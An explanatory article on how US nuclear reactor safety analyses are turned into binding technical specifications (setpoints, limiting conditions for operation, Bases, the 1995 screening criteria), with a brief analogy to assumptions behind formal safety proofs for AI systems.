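# Nuclear technical specifications: how safety analysis assumptions become binding operating limits, and whether AI could be regulated the same way

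## What does a reactor's safety analysis prove, and on what assumptions?

Technical specifications are the part of a nuclear reactor's operating licence that sets limits on how the plant may run, the tests its operator must carry out, and what the operator must do when the plant falls outside a limit. In the United States, the operator cannot change them without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. They are based on the plant's safety analysis, a set of calculations filed with the regulator to show that the plant would survive a defined list of accidents within accepted limits. The calculations rely on assumptions about conditions such as the reactor's power, the amount of water in its tanks, and how fast its pumps start. Technical specifications require the operator to keep such assumptions true. A mathematical proof that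 an AI system behaves safely also rests on assumptions about the conditions of use, and somebody has to make sure they hold once the system is in service.

### Barriers and the accidents that threaten them

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive, and the main danger to the public is that they escape. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, three barriers keep them in. The first is the cladding, thin zirconium alloy tubes that hold the uranium oxide pellets. The second is the reactor coolant system, a closed steel circuit that carries water through the core at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at about 300 °C. The third is the containment, a strong sealed building that encloses the whole circuit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power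 Plants* set a standard for each barrier. The fuel must stay within its design limits in normal operation and in the mishaps expected during the plant's life. The coolant circuit must have an "extremely low probability" of abnormal leakage or gross rupture, and the containment must be "essentially leak-tight".

The three barriers are not fully independent. Fission products keep decaying after the chain reaction stops, and their heat is enough to destroy the cladding if water does not carry it away. A broken coolant pipe therefore breaches the second barrier, the coolant system, and can lead to the failure of the first, the cladding, by letting that water escape.

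A design-basis accident is one that the applicant must show the plant can withstand before the regulator grants a licence. Designers commonly sort possible events by frequency. AREVA NP and EDF's *Assumptions and Requirements for the PCC Accident Analyses* (2012), written for the British version of the EPR, a large pressurized water reactor, has one class for events more frequent than once in a hundred years, such as a turbine trip, and another for events down to once in ten thousand years, such as the rupture of a single steam generator tube. Rarer events, down to once in a million years, are the design-basis accidents in the narrow sense, and they include large breaks in the coolant pipework. The most frequent events have the strictest limits on radioactive release. Combinations of failures, such as an accident together with the loss of an entire safety system, fall outside these classes,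 and designers handle them by other methods.

Drawing up the list of accidents to analyse takes judgement, so two competent bodies can hold similar reactors to different worst cases. US rules include a complete break of the largest coolant pipe. AREVA NP and EDF leave that break off the ordinary list, arguing that the design rules it out, and consider it separately when they check the containment.

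### Computing a loss-of-coolant accident

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* define a loss-of-coolant accident as a pipe break that lets water out faster than the normal make-up system can replace it. To calculate how such an accident would unfold, an analyst first specifies the power, pressure, temperatures and water levels of a plant in steady operation. A computer program then divides the coolant system into many small volumes and calculates the mass, momentum and energy of the water and steam in each at successive time steps.

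In the first phase, the blowdown, water flashes to steam and rushes out of the break. The chain reaction stops, but decay heat and the heat stored in the pellets raise the temperature of the cladding. As the pressure falls, tanks of water under compressed gas, called accumulators, empty into the circuit without a pump. At first, steam sweeps much of this water around the vessel and out of the break. If the break is in one of the pipes that return water to the vessel, the conservative US method requires the analyst to subtract all the emergency water injected during this period. That method is set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *ECCS Evaluation Models* (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system). Pumps then draw water from a large storage tank, and the water refills the bottom of the vessel and rises through the core. While it rises by less than an inch a second, the analyst must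 assume that only steam cools the fuel. Later the pumps recirculate the spilled water, and heat exchangers transfer the decay heat to a river, the sea or a cooling tower.

Very hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the cladding brittle, so that it may shatter when cold water reaches it. This chemistry lies behind the limits that the calculated accident must respect in the Code of Federal Regulations:

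- The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The hydrogen amounts to no more than 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- The emergency system keeps the core temperature low, and removes decay heat, for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

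The analyst must run the program for a range of break sizes, including lengthwise splits in the largest pipes, and for each break must try at least three values of the coefficient that governs how fast water escapes. If the cladding temperature is still rising as the coefficient falls to the lowest of these values, the analyst must try lower values until the temperature peaks.

### What the calculation takes as given

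Every run needs a starting state and a set of equipment that works. For a large break in a pressurized water reactor the assumptions are of these kinds:

- Starting power. The conservative US method has the reactor running at 1.02 times its licensed power, the extra 2 percent covering instrument error, and with the highest local concentration of power that the technical specifications allow.
- Starting pressure and temperature. AREVA NP and EDF take the worst combination that the plant's controls and operating limits permit, and allow for measurement uncertainty.
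- Water in tanks. The accumulators and the storage tank hold at least a stated volume, with enough dissolved boron to keep the chain reaction from restarting.
- Pumps. Each pump that the analyst counts on starts, and delivers a stated flow, within a set number of seconds. It may have to do so without the grid: AREVA NP and EDF add a loss of off-site power to accidents of this class, at the moment the turbine trips, whenever that makes the outcome worse.
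- Valves. They stand in the right position beforehand and move in time. For the valves that isolate the steam lines in a different accident, the EPR analysis allows 0.9 seconds for the signal and 5 seconds for the valve to close.
- The cooling water source. The river or sea is no warmer than a stated temperature, because a warmer source takes heat away more slowly.
- People. Operators do nothing from the control room for the first 30 minutes after the first significant signal, and nothing elsewhere in the plant for the first hour. After that they follow their emergency procedures without error.

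Under the single-failure criterion, the analyst also assumes that one component fails to do its job during the accident, and chooses the one whose loss does the most damage. The plant must still come through the accident. Several failures that result from a single occurrence count as one. This is why safety systems have two or more parallel sets of pumps and valves, known as trains. The criterion is weaker against a shared defect that disables every train at once, and the Code of Federal Regulations still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of duplicated equipment among the matters that the design criteria have yet to settle.

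The single-failure criterion also assumes that the safety system was intact when the accident began. If a plant has two trains and the analyst assumes that one fails during the accident, both must have been working beforehand. While an operator has one train out for repair, the plant can no longer tolerate that failure. Designers can allow for this by adding trains. For safety systems that need maintenance while the reactor runs, AREVA NP and EDF require the analyst to assume that one train is already out of service and then apply the single failure as well. The EPR's four trains of low-pressure injection help meet this requirement.

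A pessimistic analysis sometimes assumes that equipment works. Low pressure in the containment slows the refilling of the core, so analysts using the US method assume, when calculating refilling, that every system for reducing containment pressure works. Similarly, AREVA NP and EDF do not count on equipment outside the safety classes when it would help, but assume it runs normally when it would make things worse. A change that looks like an improvement can therefore take a plant outside the conditions its analysis covers.

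### A conditional result

The outcome of all this work is a conditional statement. For every accident on the list:

*If A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ hold, then the consequences stay within the limits.*

The analysis assumes bounds on the plant's condition, such as a maximum power and a minimum volume in a tank. It falls short of strict proof because the computer program only approximates the physics. The conservative method compensates with margins, such as assuming decay heat 1.2 times the value in a 1971 industry standard. US rules also permit a realistic calculation if the analyst estimates its uncertainty and shows a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the criteria. AREVA NP and EDF ask for at least 95 percent confidence where analysts quantify the uncertainty.

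If the storage tank holds a tenth less than the analysis assumed, the analysis no longer shows that the core would not melt in an accident, and the licence depended on showing that. The core quite possibly would not melt even so, because the other assumptions in the calculation are so pessimistic.

A safety analysis depends on assumptions that the calculation itself cannot make true. Some, such as the rate at which zirconium reacts with steam, are established by experiment, and no operator can change them. Others describe the state of the plant, which can change: pumps wear, instruments drift, a technician leaves a valve shut after a test, or a hot summer warms the river that supplies cooling water. The analysis takes months but the reactor runs for decades, so somebody at the plant has to keep these assumptions true every day the reactor operates.

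A formal guarantee about software, meaning a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold, has the same form. Take a program that brakes a car for a stationary obstacle. Let the car travel at no more than speed *v*, let the brakes act within time *t* and then slow the car by at least *a*, and let the sensors detect the obstacle from a distance of at least *d*. The car stops in time if

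*vt* + *v*²/2*a* < *d*.

The algebra is exact, whereas reactor calculations are not. But on an icy road, *a* may fall below the assumed value, in which case the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the car.

### From the analysis to the licence

US law ties the assumptions to the licence through technical specifications. Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now in the U.S. Code's *License applications*, requires anyone who applies to operate a reactor to state these specifications. They cover the nuclear material, the place of use, the "specific characteristics of the facility" and whatever else the regulator needs to find that operation will adequately protect public health and safety. The specifications "shall be a part of any license issued".

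The statute does not explain how to arrive at technical specifications. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, did so in a rule published in the Federal Register on 17 December 1968. An applicant files a preliminary safety analysis report to obtain a construction permit and a final one to obtain the operating licence. The final report describes the plant, gives the limits on its operation and presents the safety analysis. The applicant must identify the likely subjects of technical specifications at the preliminary stage, so that any unworkable limits can be found before construction begins. Under the rule, the specifications in the licence "will be derived from the analyses and evaluation" in the safety analysis report. That sentence remains unchanged in *Technical specifications* in the current Code of Federal Regulations, where it precedes a list of categories that runs from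 safety limits to administrative controls.

Technical specifications are derived from the safety analysis, but the analysis also depends on them. For example, the analyst takes the permitted concentration of power from the specifications. The applicant proposes a limit and calculates the accident with the plant operating at that limit. If the result is acceptable, the limit becomes binding. Better knowledge of the plant does not automatically loosen it. An operator with more accurate instruments may now justify a margin smaller than 2 percent on starting power, but as the NRC (1999) pointed out when it proposed that change, the licensed power level is itself in the technical specifications, and raising it requires a licence amendment.

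The 1968 rule deliberately left most of the safety analysis report out of the technical specifications. The Commission had found that its earlier system required more detail than was necessary for public safety, and it wanted to focus attention on the items directly related to the barriers. If a licence designated no technical specifications, the entire safety analysis report would count as technical specifications.

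Other countries use the same idea under the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) term, "operational limits and conditions". In its safety guide SSG-70, the IAEA (2022) notes that some states say "technical specifications" instead, and explains that the limits for normal operation are meant to ensure that the safety analysis report's assumptions "remain applicable to the operating conditions".

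## How is an assumption turned into a number the operator must keep to?

The simplest way is to copy the analyst's figure. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text on boiling water reactors, gives the example of a safety analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), for which the technical specifications impose the same limit. Most figures need more work, because the analyst uses the true pressure in the pipe at a given instant, while the operator relies on a gauge that may misread, a protection system that takes time to act, and pumps that may have failed since they were last tested. Keeping one assumption true can therefore take several kinds of requirement.

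### The categories of requirement

The Code of Federal Regulations divides the requirements for an operating reactor into five categories, the first of which covers safety limits and the settings of automatic protective devices. A safety limit is a bound on a process variable, such as pressure or temperature, that protects one of the physical barriers against radioactive release. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, a model text for reactors of Westinghouse design, has only one safety limit for coolant pressure and a few for the fuel. The centre of the hottest fuel pellet must stay below 5,080 °F, and this limit falls by 58 °F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of heat produced per tonne of uranium. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and find the cause, and may not restart until the NRC agrees. The Westinghouse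 text allows one hour to stop the chain reaction. If the reactor is already shut down and the coolant pressure exceeds its limit, the operator has five minutes to lower the pressure.

An operator cannot reliably catch a sudden rise in pressure by hand, so the first category also includes limiting safety system settings, the values at which automatic devices act. Where a variable has a safety limit, the applicant must choose a setting that lets the device correct the situation before the variable reaches that limit. A typical device trips the reactor, meaning it drops all the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. In the Westinghouse text, one such trip occurs at 109 percent of the licensed power. Because the requirement applies to the instrument's setting, an operator can violate it even while the reactor is running normally.

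Limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) make up most of the document. An LCO is the lowest level of equipment capability or performance at which the plant may keep running normally. Some LCOs require working equipment. For example, the three safety valves that relieve excess coolant pressure must be operable, meaning they can do their job and have all the power, cooling and instruments they need for it. Other LCOs restrict the state of the plant. One allows no more than a gallon a minute of coolant leakage from an unidentified source. The accumulators, the storage tank for emergency water and the river or sea that takes away the heat all have LCOs, and the regulation contains criteria for deciding what else needs one. When an LCO is not met, the operator must shut down or take the remedial action the specifications permit, within a set time. An operator who takes that remedial action in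 time doesn't need the NRC's permission to keep the plant running.

Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) are met. They matter most for equipment that stands idle, such as an emergency pump, which can be broken for months without anyone noticing because normal operation doesn't expose the fault. In a guide for plants that reprocess spent fuel, the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) described the two as complementary, with the LCO setting a system's minimum performance and the surveillance requirement setting how often and how thoroughly the operator must demonstrate it.

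Design features are physical characteristics of the plant that do not need daily measurement, such as construction materials and the geometry of components. The regulation includes a feature in this category if altering it would significantly affect safety and no earlier category covers it. In the Westinghouse text, the design features chapter is short and covers the site, the reactor core and fuel storage. The operator must not alter these features without the NRC's approval.

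The last category, administrative controls, binds the organisation through requirements on management, staff qualifications, written procedures, record-keeping, audits and reports. The accident analysis assumes that operators follow their emergency procedures without error. No licence condition can guarantee this, but administrative controls can require that the procedures exist and that qualified people are there to use them.

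### From 2,735 to 2,385

A safety limit, an automatic setting and LCOs all relate to coolant pressure in a Westinghouse plant. The NRC prints typical values for them in brackets because each plant substitutes its own.

The chain starts with the strength of the steel. Engineers design the coolant system for 2,500 psia, which is pressure counted from a vacuum instead of from the atmosphere. The reasons for each specification, known as the Bases, fill a separate volume. According to that volume of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers allows the pressure to exceed the design figure by no more than 10 percent, both in normal operation and in the mishaps expected during the plant's life. Subtracting atmospheric pressure, about 15 pounds per square inch, gives the safety limit:

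2,500 × 1.10 = 2,750 psia ≈ 2,735 psig, or about 189 bar.

The pipes do not burst at this pressure. Engineers test every component at 125 percent of the design pressure before the first fuel goes in.

The next number, a pressure *A*, comes from the accident analysis. Suppose the turbine stops and the reactor's heat can't be removed. The coolant warms and expands, and its pressure rises until the protection system trips the reactor. The pressure keeps rising for a while because the signal has to pass through the electronics, the magnets have to release the control rods, the rods have to fall, and the fuel is still hot. The analyst assumes that the trip comes at *A*, well below the safety limit of 2,735 psig, and calculates whether the peak stays under that limit. Safety valves help to limit the peak. They open at between 2,460 and 2,510 psig, within 1 percent of the design pressure.

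The value of *A* belongs to each plant's own analysis. For illustration, take it as 2,410 psig. Technicians cannot simply set the instrument to 2,410, because sensors misread and electronics drift, and an instrument with that setting might really trip at 2,425. They have to set it lower by an allowance *U* for all the errors that could delay the trip:

setpoint ≤ *A* − *U*.

The setpoint in the Westinghouse text is 2,385 psig. With the illustrative value of *A*, that leaves 25 psi for the total error.

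A further number, the allowable value, divides this allowance in two. It is 2,396 psig, the highest setting at which an instrument channel still counts as operable when a technician tests it. The 11 psi between the setpoint and the allowable value cover drift that a test can detect, and the remaining 14 psi in the illustration must cover errors that it misses. In the more frequent of the routine tests, the technician injects a signal as close to the sensor as practicable, so the test does not reveal errors in the sensor itself.

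| Pressure (psig) | Significance |
|---|---|
| about 2,200 | Normal operation |
| 2,385 | Trip setpoint |
| 2,396 | Allowable value at a test |
| 2,410 (illustrative) | Trip value assumed in the analysis |
| 2,460 to 2,510 | Safety valves open |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |
| about 3,110 | Pressure test before first operation |

The specifications also guard against an error in the allowance itself. The plant has a calculated tolerance for how far a setting should drift between tests. If a technician finds a channel outside that tolerance, the operator must confirm that it is working properly before returning it to service, because an instrument that drifts faster than expected undermines the estimate of *U*, which the setpoint is based on. After every test, the technician must also bring the setting back close to 2,385. Otherwise, a series of small drifts, each acceptable on its own, could use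 up the margin.

The gaps in the table have different purposes, which the Atomic Energy Commission set out for reprocessing plants, where a similar scheme applied. In the zone above the safety limit, the consequences may be unacceptable, or nobody has analysed them. Engineers usually cannot locate the true point of failure within that zone, partly because it shifts with other variables. Going slightly over a safety limit would therefore probably do no harm. However, only a serious malfunction or departure from procedure would push the reactor past the limit, which is a reason to keep it shut down until someone finds the cause.

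The gap between the safety limit and the setpoint allows for response times and instrument errors. The gap between the setpoint and normal operation keeps the protection system from acting unnecessarily. Pressure fluctuates and operators make small mistakes, so a setpoint just above 2,200 psig would trip the reactor over minor disturbances. An applicant therefore needs a setpoint low enough to satisfy the analysis, but wants it high enough to avoid interrupting operation.

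### One specification in full

The first technical specifications differed from plant to plant. According to the NRC's training manual, operators and inspectors also interpreted them differently, and in the 1970s the agency began to write standard ones for each type of reactor. The Westinghouse standard is now in its fifth revision, from September 2021, and the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* also include versions with generic changes approved since then. A standard becomes binding only when a plant adopts its text, filling in its own values where the standard has brackets, and the NRC makes it part of the licence.

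LCO 3.4.1, for example, limits the pressure, temperature and flow of the coolant to prevent "departure from nucleate boiling", or DNB. Small bubbles on hot cladding carry heat away very well. If the cladding gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates it. The cladding temperature then rises sharply, and its zirconium may begin to react with the water. Low pressure, hot coolant and slow flow all make DNB more likely.

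Engineers express the distance from DNB as the rate of heat flow at which the film would form divided by the actual rate at the same place. The safety limit for this ratio is 1.17. It is higher than 1 because the formula that predicts when the film forms comes from experiments whose results vary somewhat, and designers want a 95 percent probability, at a 95 percent confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod avoids DNB. Operators have no gauge for this ratio, so the LCO limits three quantities that instruments can measure.

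| Part of the specification | LCO 3.4.1 |
|---|---|
| Limits | Pressure at or above, and average temperature at or below, the values in the core operating limits report. Total flow at least 284,000 gallons per minute, and at or above the value in the same report. |
| Applicability | Mode 1. The pressure limit does not apply while power is changing by more than 5 percent per minute, or during a step change of more than 10 percent. |
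| Condition A: one or more of the three outside its limit | Restore it within 2 hours. |
| Condition B: action A not completed in time | Be in Mode 2 within 6 hours. |
| Surveillance | Check all three every 12 hours. Measure total flow by a precision heat balance every 18 months. |

Every LCO states the limit first, then the circumstances in which it applies, followed by a table of actions (with columns for condition, required action and completion time) and a table of tests with their frequencies. Defined terms such as OPERABLE appear in capitals so that a reader under time pressure knows to apply the definition rather than the everyday meaning. The words AND and OR link multiple actions, and indentation shows which alternatives belong together.

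The modes are six standard states of the reactor, from power operation to refuelling. Mode 1 means running at more than 5 percent of licensed power. In Mode 2 the reactor is starting up or running at 5 percent or less, and the fuel produces too little heat for a steam film to be much of a threat. Under Condition B, the operator therefore brings the plant to Mode 2, where the LCO no longer applies. The operator does not have to cool the reactor down or even stop the chain reaction.

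The pressure and temperature limits are in the core operating limits report, not in the specification itself. The operator revises this report for each new load of fuel, because the arrangement of fresh and used fuel affects how close the core comes to DNB. Keeping these limits out of the licence avoids an amendment at each refuelling. The operator still cannot choose the values freely, because one of the administrative controls governs how it must determine them. For flow, the licence also still contains a minimum of 284,000 gallons per minute, about 18 cubic metres a second.

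The 18-month test measures flow indirectly. If the core produces heat at a rate *Q* and each kilogram of water gains an amount of heat *Δh* on its way through, the mass flow is

*ṁ* = *Q* / *Δh*.

This checks the ordinary flow instruments, which staff read every 12 hours. The balance requires the plant to be running close to full output, so the operator has 24 hours after the reactor reaches 90 percent power to do it.

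The safety limit and the trip described earlier protect the steel from high pressure. LCO 3.4.1 instead sets a minimum pressure, because low pressure threatens the cladding. For the same reason, the same instruments also have a low-pressure trip, at 1,900 psig.

The Bases link the limits to the accident analysis. For McGuire, a North Carolina plant with two Westinghouse reactors, the NRC publishes them as *RCS Pressure, Temperature, and Flow DNB Limits*, which explains that the safety analyses "assume initial conditions within the normal steady state envelope". Keeping pressure, temperature and flow inside the limits ensures that the DNB ratio stays high enough in each transient analysed. An analyst calculating what happens when a coolant pump stops has to start from some flow, and LCO 3.4.1 requires the operator to maintain at least that flow in daily operation.

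The flow limit also supports the trip settings. According to the NRC's standard Bases, the trips protect the core "in combination with all the LCOs". If the flow were already too low when a pump failed, even a correctly set trip could come too late. The safety limit on DNB therefore depends on both the trip settings and the LCOs, and a plant can lose the protection by breaking either.

### Writing down the reasons

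An applicant for a licence must submit a summary of the reasons for every proposed specification except the administrative controls. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this summary does not become part of the specifications. The Atomic Energy Commission stated, "Only the specifications are binding upon the licensee."

The Commission still wanted the Bases because, as experience and technical knowledge accumulate, someone eventually proposes to change a limit. Engineers who have the reason for the limit in writing can work out what the change would affect, rather than having to leave a bare number such as 2,385 alone forever or guess how much of it is margin. The specifications and their Bases together also show more than a list of limits would about how a plant's safety features depend on one another.

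Operators also use the Bases for day-to-day judgements. A specification may require a system to be operable without settling whether a particular defect makes it inoperable. In its manual, the NRC instructs trainees always to consult the Bases before reaching a conclusion, which gives the Bases some practical force even though they are not legally binding. One weakness is that an operator may revise the Bases without a licence amendment if the change passes a test in a separate NRC rule, so the explanation people use to interpret a limit can change while its wording stays the same.

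The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 did not know the most important reason for one of the limits they had to keep to. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used water as coolant and graphite to slow the neutrons. The limit was a minimum "operating reactivity margin", a measure of how much neutron absorption the control rods in the core were providing, expressed as a number of rods. A low margin meant that the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods. A reconstruction in Nuclear Engineering International puts the margin at eight rods at 01:22:30 on 26 April, below the permitted minimum. Just over a minute later, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button.

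With so few rods in the core, pressing that button was dangerous. Chernobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, says a low margin turned the emergency protection "into the instrument of its power runaway". The lower part of each rod assembly was graphite, and as a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived. Water absorbs neutrons, so the power there rose. The effect was large when almost all the rods started from the top together.

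Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test that night, maintained in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation never mentioned this. He wrote that staff at Chernobyl and other RBMK plants believed the restriction had a different purpose. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident, so he had a motive to blame the documents. But the plant's own account also faults the design, which gave operators no instrument for the margin and no automatic protection if it fell too low. INSAG-7, the second report on the accident by the IAEA's safety advisory group, also shifted the emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, and criticised how the Soviet nuclear industry regulated and managed safety.

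The reactor's ability to shut down safely depended on the margin. In American terms, the margin was a limiting condition, but it had no adequate surveillance requirement, no automatic setting and no proper statement of its basis. An operator who is mistaken about a limit's purpose will judge the risk of crossing it by the wrong purpose, and may accept a breach that someone who knew the real purpose would refuse.

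Better Bases might not have been enough. Dyatlov suspected that even the designers did not clearly understand the danger, and if he was right, they could not have explained it in the Bases. The operators also could not have known the margin in time, because the plant's computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, according to the Nuclear Engineering International reconstruction. Only the investigators had the figure of eight rods.

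## Which assumptions get a binding limit, and which are left out?

The 1968 rule set a minimum for technical specifications but no maximum. The Code of Federal Regulations allowed the Commission to go beyond the specifications derived from the safety analysis and add any others it "finds appropriate". The rule contained no test for deciding whether a particular item belonged in the licence.

### Growth without a test

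The Code still provides that if a licence designates no specifications, the entire safety analysis report is binding. The operator of such a plant would need the NRC's approval to change anything the report describes. Other plants escaped that burden in 1968, but much of it returned over the next two decades. In explaining a later rule, the NRC acknowledged in the Federal Register (1995) that since 1969 specifications had come to include "essentially all other Commission requirements" for operating power reactors, as well as those derived from the safety analysis. Applications to amend the specifications increased several-fold.

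By 1988 the standard specifications for Westinghouse plants contained 165 LCOs. Those for plants built by Babcock and Wilcox, another US supplier, contained 137, including ones for seismic and weather instruments, yard fire hydrants and communications during refuelling.

Extra requirements can do harm, because each one is another possible reason for a shutdown. A shutdown changes temperatures, pressures and flows throughout the plant, which could cause other equipment to fail. The NRC expected shorter specifications to cause fewer of these disturbances. It also argued that minor requirements were diverting its own attention and the operators' from important ones.

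In 1979, an appeal board within the NRC tried to define the purpose of technical specifications in a case about the Trojan plant in Oregon. Its decision, ALAB-531, reserved them for conditions needed to rule out an abnormal event that would pose "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". The state of Oregon had raised the general question of what belongs in technical specifications, and the Commission decided to review that question, according to the NRC's *Affirmative Session 79-30 re SECY-A-79-54, review of ALAB-531* (2024).

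The board's standard describes the purpose of technical specifications, but an engineer would struggle to use it to decide which assumptions need a binding limit. A half-empty accumulator threatens nobody until a pipe breaks, so a strict reader would remove the limit on its water level from the licence. Almost nothing would be removed by a reader who counted anything that might contribute to a dangerous event. The Commission later adopted the standard as a statement of purpose but called it "subjective".

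In March 1982 the NRC proposed splitting the specifications into two tiers. The upper tier would have stayed in the licence, and the operator would still have needed prior approval to change it. The operator could have changed most of the lower tier, the "supplemental specifications", without prior approval, and the NRC would have reviewed those changes when they happened. The agency deferred the proposal, partly because it had more urgent work and partly because it had trouble defining which items belonged in which tier.

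### The four criteria

Two studies in 1985, one by an NRC task group and one by an industry committee, proposed criteria for deciding which items should get a binding limit. The Commission adapted three of them in an interim policy statement in February 1987 (reproduced in Miraglia, 1990, *CRGR Briefing on the New Standard Technical Specifications (STS)*) and added a fourth in its final policy statement in July 1993. The NRC's staff suggested leaving the criteria in the policy statement, but the Commission wanted them in a regulation (Taylor, 1994, *Proposed Rulemaking Package for 10 CFR 50.36*). The rule took effect on 18 August 1995. It requires a limiting condition for operation (LCO) for every item that meets at least one criterion, although operators with older licences do not have to convert their technical specifications.

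Criterion 1 covers instruments that detect a significant deterioration of the reactor coolant circuit and show it in the control room. The standard example is the leak detection system, because detecting a leak can give operators time to shut down before a pipe breaks. When the NRC staff applied the criterion in 1988, they included only instruments that detect actual leaks. They excluded those that detect earlier warning signs or help find the source, such as monitors for loose parts in the circuit. In the Babcock and Wilcox specifications, leak detection was the only item that met the criterion.

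Criterion 2 covers assumptions about the plant's state when an accident begins. It applies to any "process variable, design feature, or operating restriction that is an initial condition" of an accident analysis in which a barrier fails or is threatened. This is why LCO 3.4.1 limits pressure, temperature and flow. The same criterion covers the minimum wait between shutdown and moving used fuel, because the analysis of a dropped fuel assembly assumes that the shortest-lived fission products have already decayed. Under the 1987 statement, the risk to the public is presumed to be acceptably low as long as the operator keeps such variables within the assumed values.

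Criterion 3 covers equipment that has to work once an accident has started. In the rule, this is the "primary success path", the combination of equipment that keeps the consequences within limits even after a single failure. It includes, for example, the containment spray system, which lowers pressure in the building after a pipe break. The power supplies, cooling and signals that such equipment needs also meet the criterion, but backups do not. For instance, some reactors have a device that blocks the withdrawal of control rods if power rises too far during startup, but it doesn't meet the criterion because it only backs up an automatic trip. Accumulators meet both criterion 2 and criterion 3, since the analyst assumes they hold a certain volume of water at the start and also counts on them to discharge it.

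The stricter the result the analysis must achieve, the more equipment falls on the success path. The dose limits that the NRC applies when it reviews a plant can be a small fraction of those in its regulations. The NRC staff chose the stricter limits to decide what gets a binding limit, which brings in equipment that would be unnecessary under the looser ones.

Criteria 1 to 3 are based on the accidents in the safety analysis, so they can miss equipment that matters only in other accidents. Criterion 4 is meant to cover such equipment. It applies to any equipment that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be important to public safety. This kind of assessment estimates how often various combinations of failures would damage the core, including combinations that the design-basis analysis leaves out. One system that qualifies under Criterion 4 is the standby liquid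 control system of a boiling water reactor, which injects a boron solution to stop the chain reaction if the control rods fail to go in. The Commission named three other systems with it: residual heat removal, the reactor core isolation cooling system or its equivalent, and the automatic trip of the recirculation pumps.

Criterion 4 was also the most disputed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the NRC independent technical advice, wanted a clearer definition of the criterion's key phrase, "significant to public health and safety". An industry representative objected that the criterion went further than adequate protection of the public, the legal standard behind the other three. The Commission answered that an item could qualify because adequate protection required it or because it gave "substantial additional protection". It promised more guidance later but left the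 threshold to judgement, much as ALAB-531 had.

Some commenters argued that if risk assessment could add an important item to the specifications, it should also be able to remove an unimportant one. The final policy statement, which Grimes (1994) sent to a member of the public, rejected this for anything that met one of the first three criteria. A low risk estimate could support removing such an item only if a conventional review of the accident analysis also supported it. The Commission still allowed risk assessment to be used to find gaps in the accident analysis.

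### Which initial conditions count

The 1987 version of criterion 2 mentioned only process variables, and its explanation referred to variables that are "monitored and controlled during power operation". Read narrowly, this could have limited the criterion to what operators can see and adjust from the control room. The staff rejected that reading in 1988 because an accident analysis also depends on quantities that are not displayed there.

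The staff concluded that quantities core engineers check periodically need limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) just as much as a pressure shown on a dial does. One is the moderator temperature coefficient, which expresses how strongly the chain reaction speeds up or slows down as the coolant warms. Analysts need it for any accident that changes the coolant's temperature. Others are the hot channel factors, which describe how far the hottest parts of the core exceed the average. The engineers report the results to the licensed operators, who act on them.

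The final wording of criterion 2 added design features and operating restrictions to process variables, so that it would cover some equipment and restrictions that prevent accidents nobody has analysed. For example, valves and interlocks separate the high-pressure coolant circuit from piping built for low pressure. If they let the two connect at the wrong moment, coolant could burst the low-pressure piping.

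The staff excluded "purely design requirements" from criterion 2, which covered a design feature only if operating personnel controlled it. Builders set the thickness of a concrete wall, for example, and it changes only if someone alters the structure or the concrete deteriorates, so operators don't have to keep it within limits. The separate design features category in the specifications covers some characteristics of this kind, but many assumptions about the building and its surroundings remain only in the safety analysis report.

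Local hazards could justify an exception. Most plants don't need an LCO for chlorine detectors, but the staff thought one might be appropriate for a plant near a large store of chlorine, which could incapacitate the operators if it escaped. Similarly, a plant that is especially vulnerable to flooding might need an LCO for its special flood protection.

### The screening of 1988

The owners of each supplier's reactors went through the standard specifications and proposed which LCOs to keep. The NRC staff concentrated on the proposed removals and generally did not check the owners' reasons for keeping an item. This saved effort where a mistake would do the least damage, since wrongly keeping a requirement wastes time but wrongly removing one can weaken protection.

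| Reactor type | LCOs before | Kept | Could move out | Share that could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and Wilcox | 137 | 75 | 62 | 45% |
| Westinghouse | 165 | 92 | 73 | 44% |
| Combustion Engineering | 159 | 87 | 72 | 45% |
| General Electric BWR/4 | 124 | 81 | 43 | 35% |
| General Electric BWR/6 | 144 | 86 | 58 | 40% |

Of the LCOs that could move out, some could leave the specifications completely, others only in part, and a few could become tests under another LCO. For Babcock and Wilcox plants, the items that could move out included the seismic and weather instruments, limits on crane travel over the spent fuel pool, and most of the rules on routine radioactive discharges.

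The staff disagreed with the owners on two points. They were not convinced that all of the less essential instruments for monitoring the plant after an accident could safely be removed from the specifications, because recent risk studies had shown how much depended on operators' recovery actions. They also insisted on keeping the instruments for shutting the plant down from outside the control room. These met none of the three original criteria, but a fire could force operators to leave the control room, and fires could contribute significantly to the chance of a core melting.

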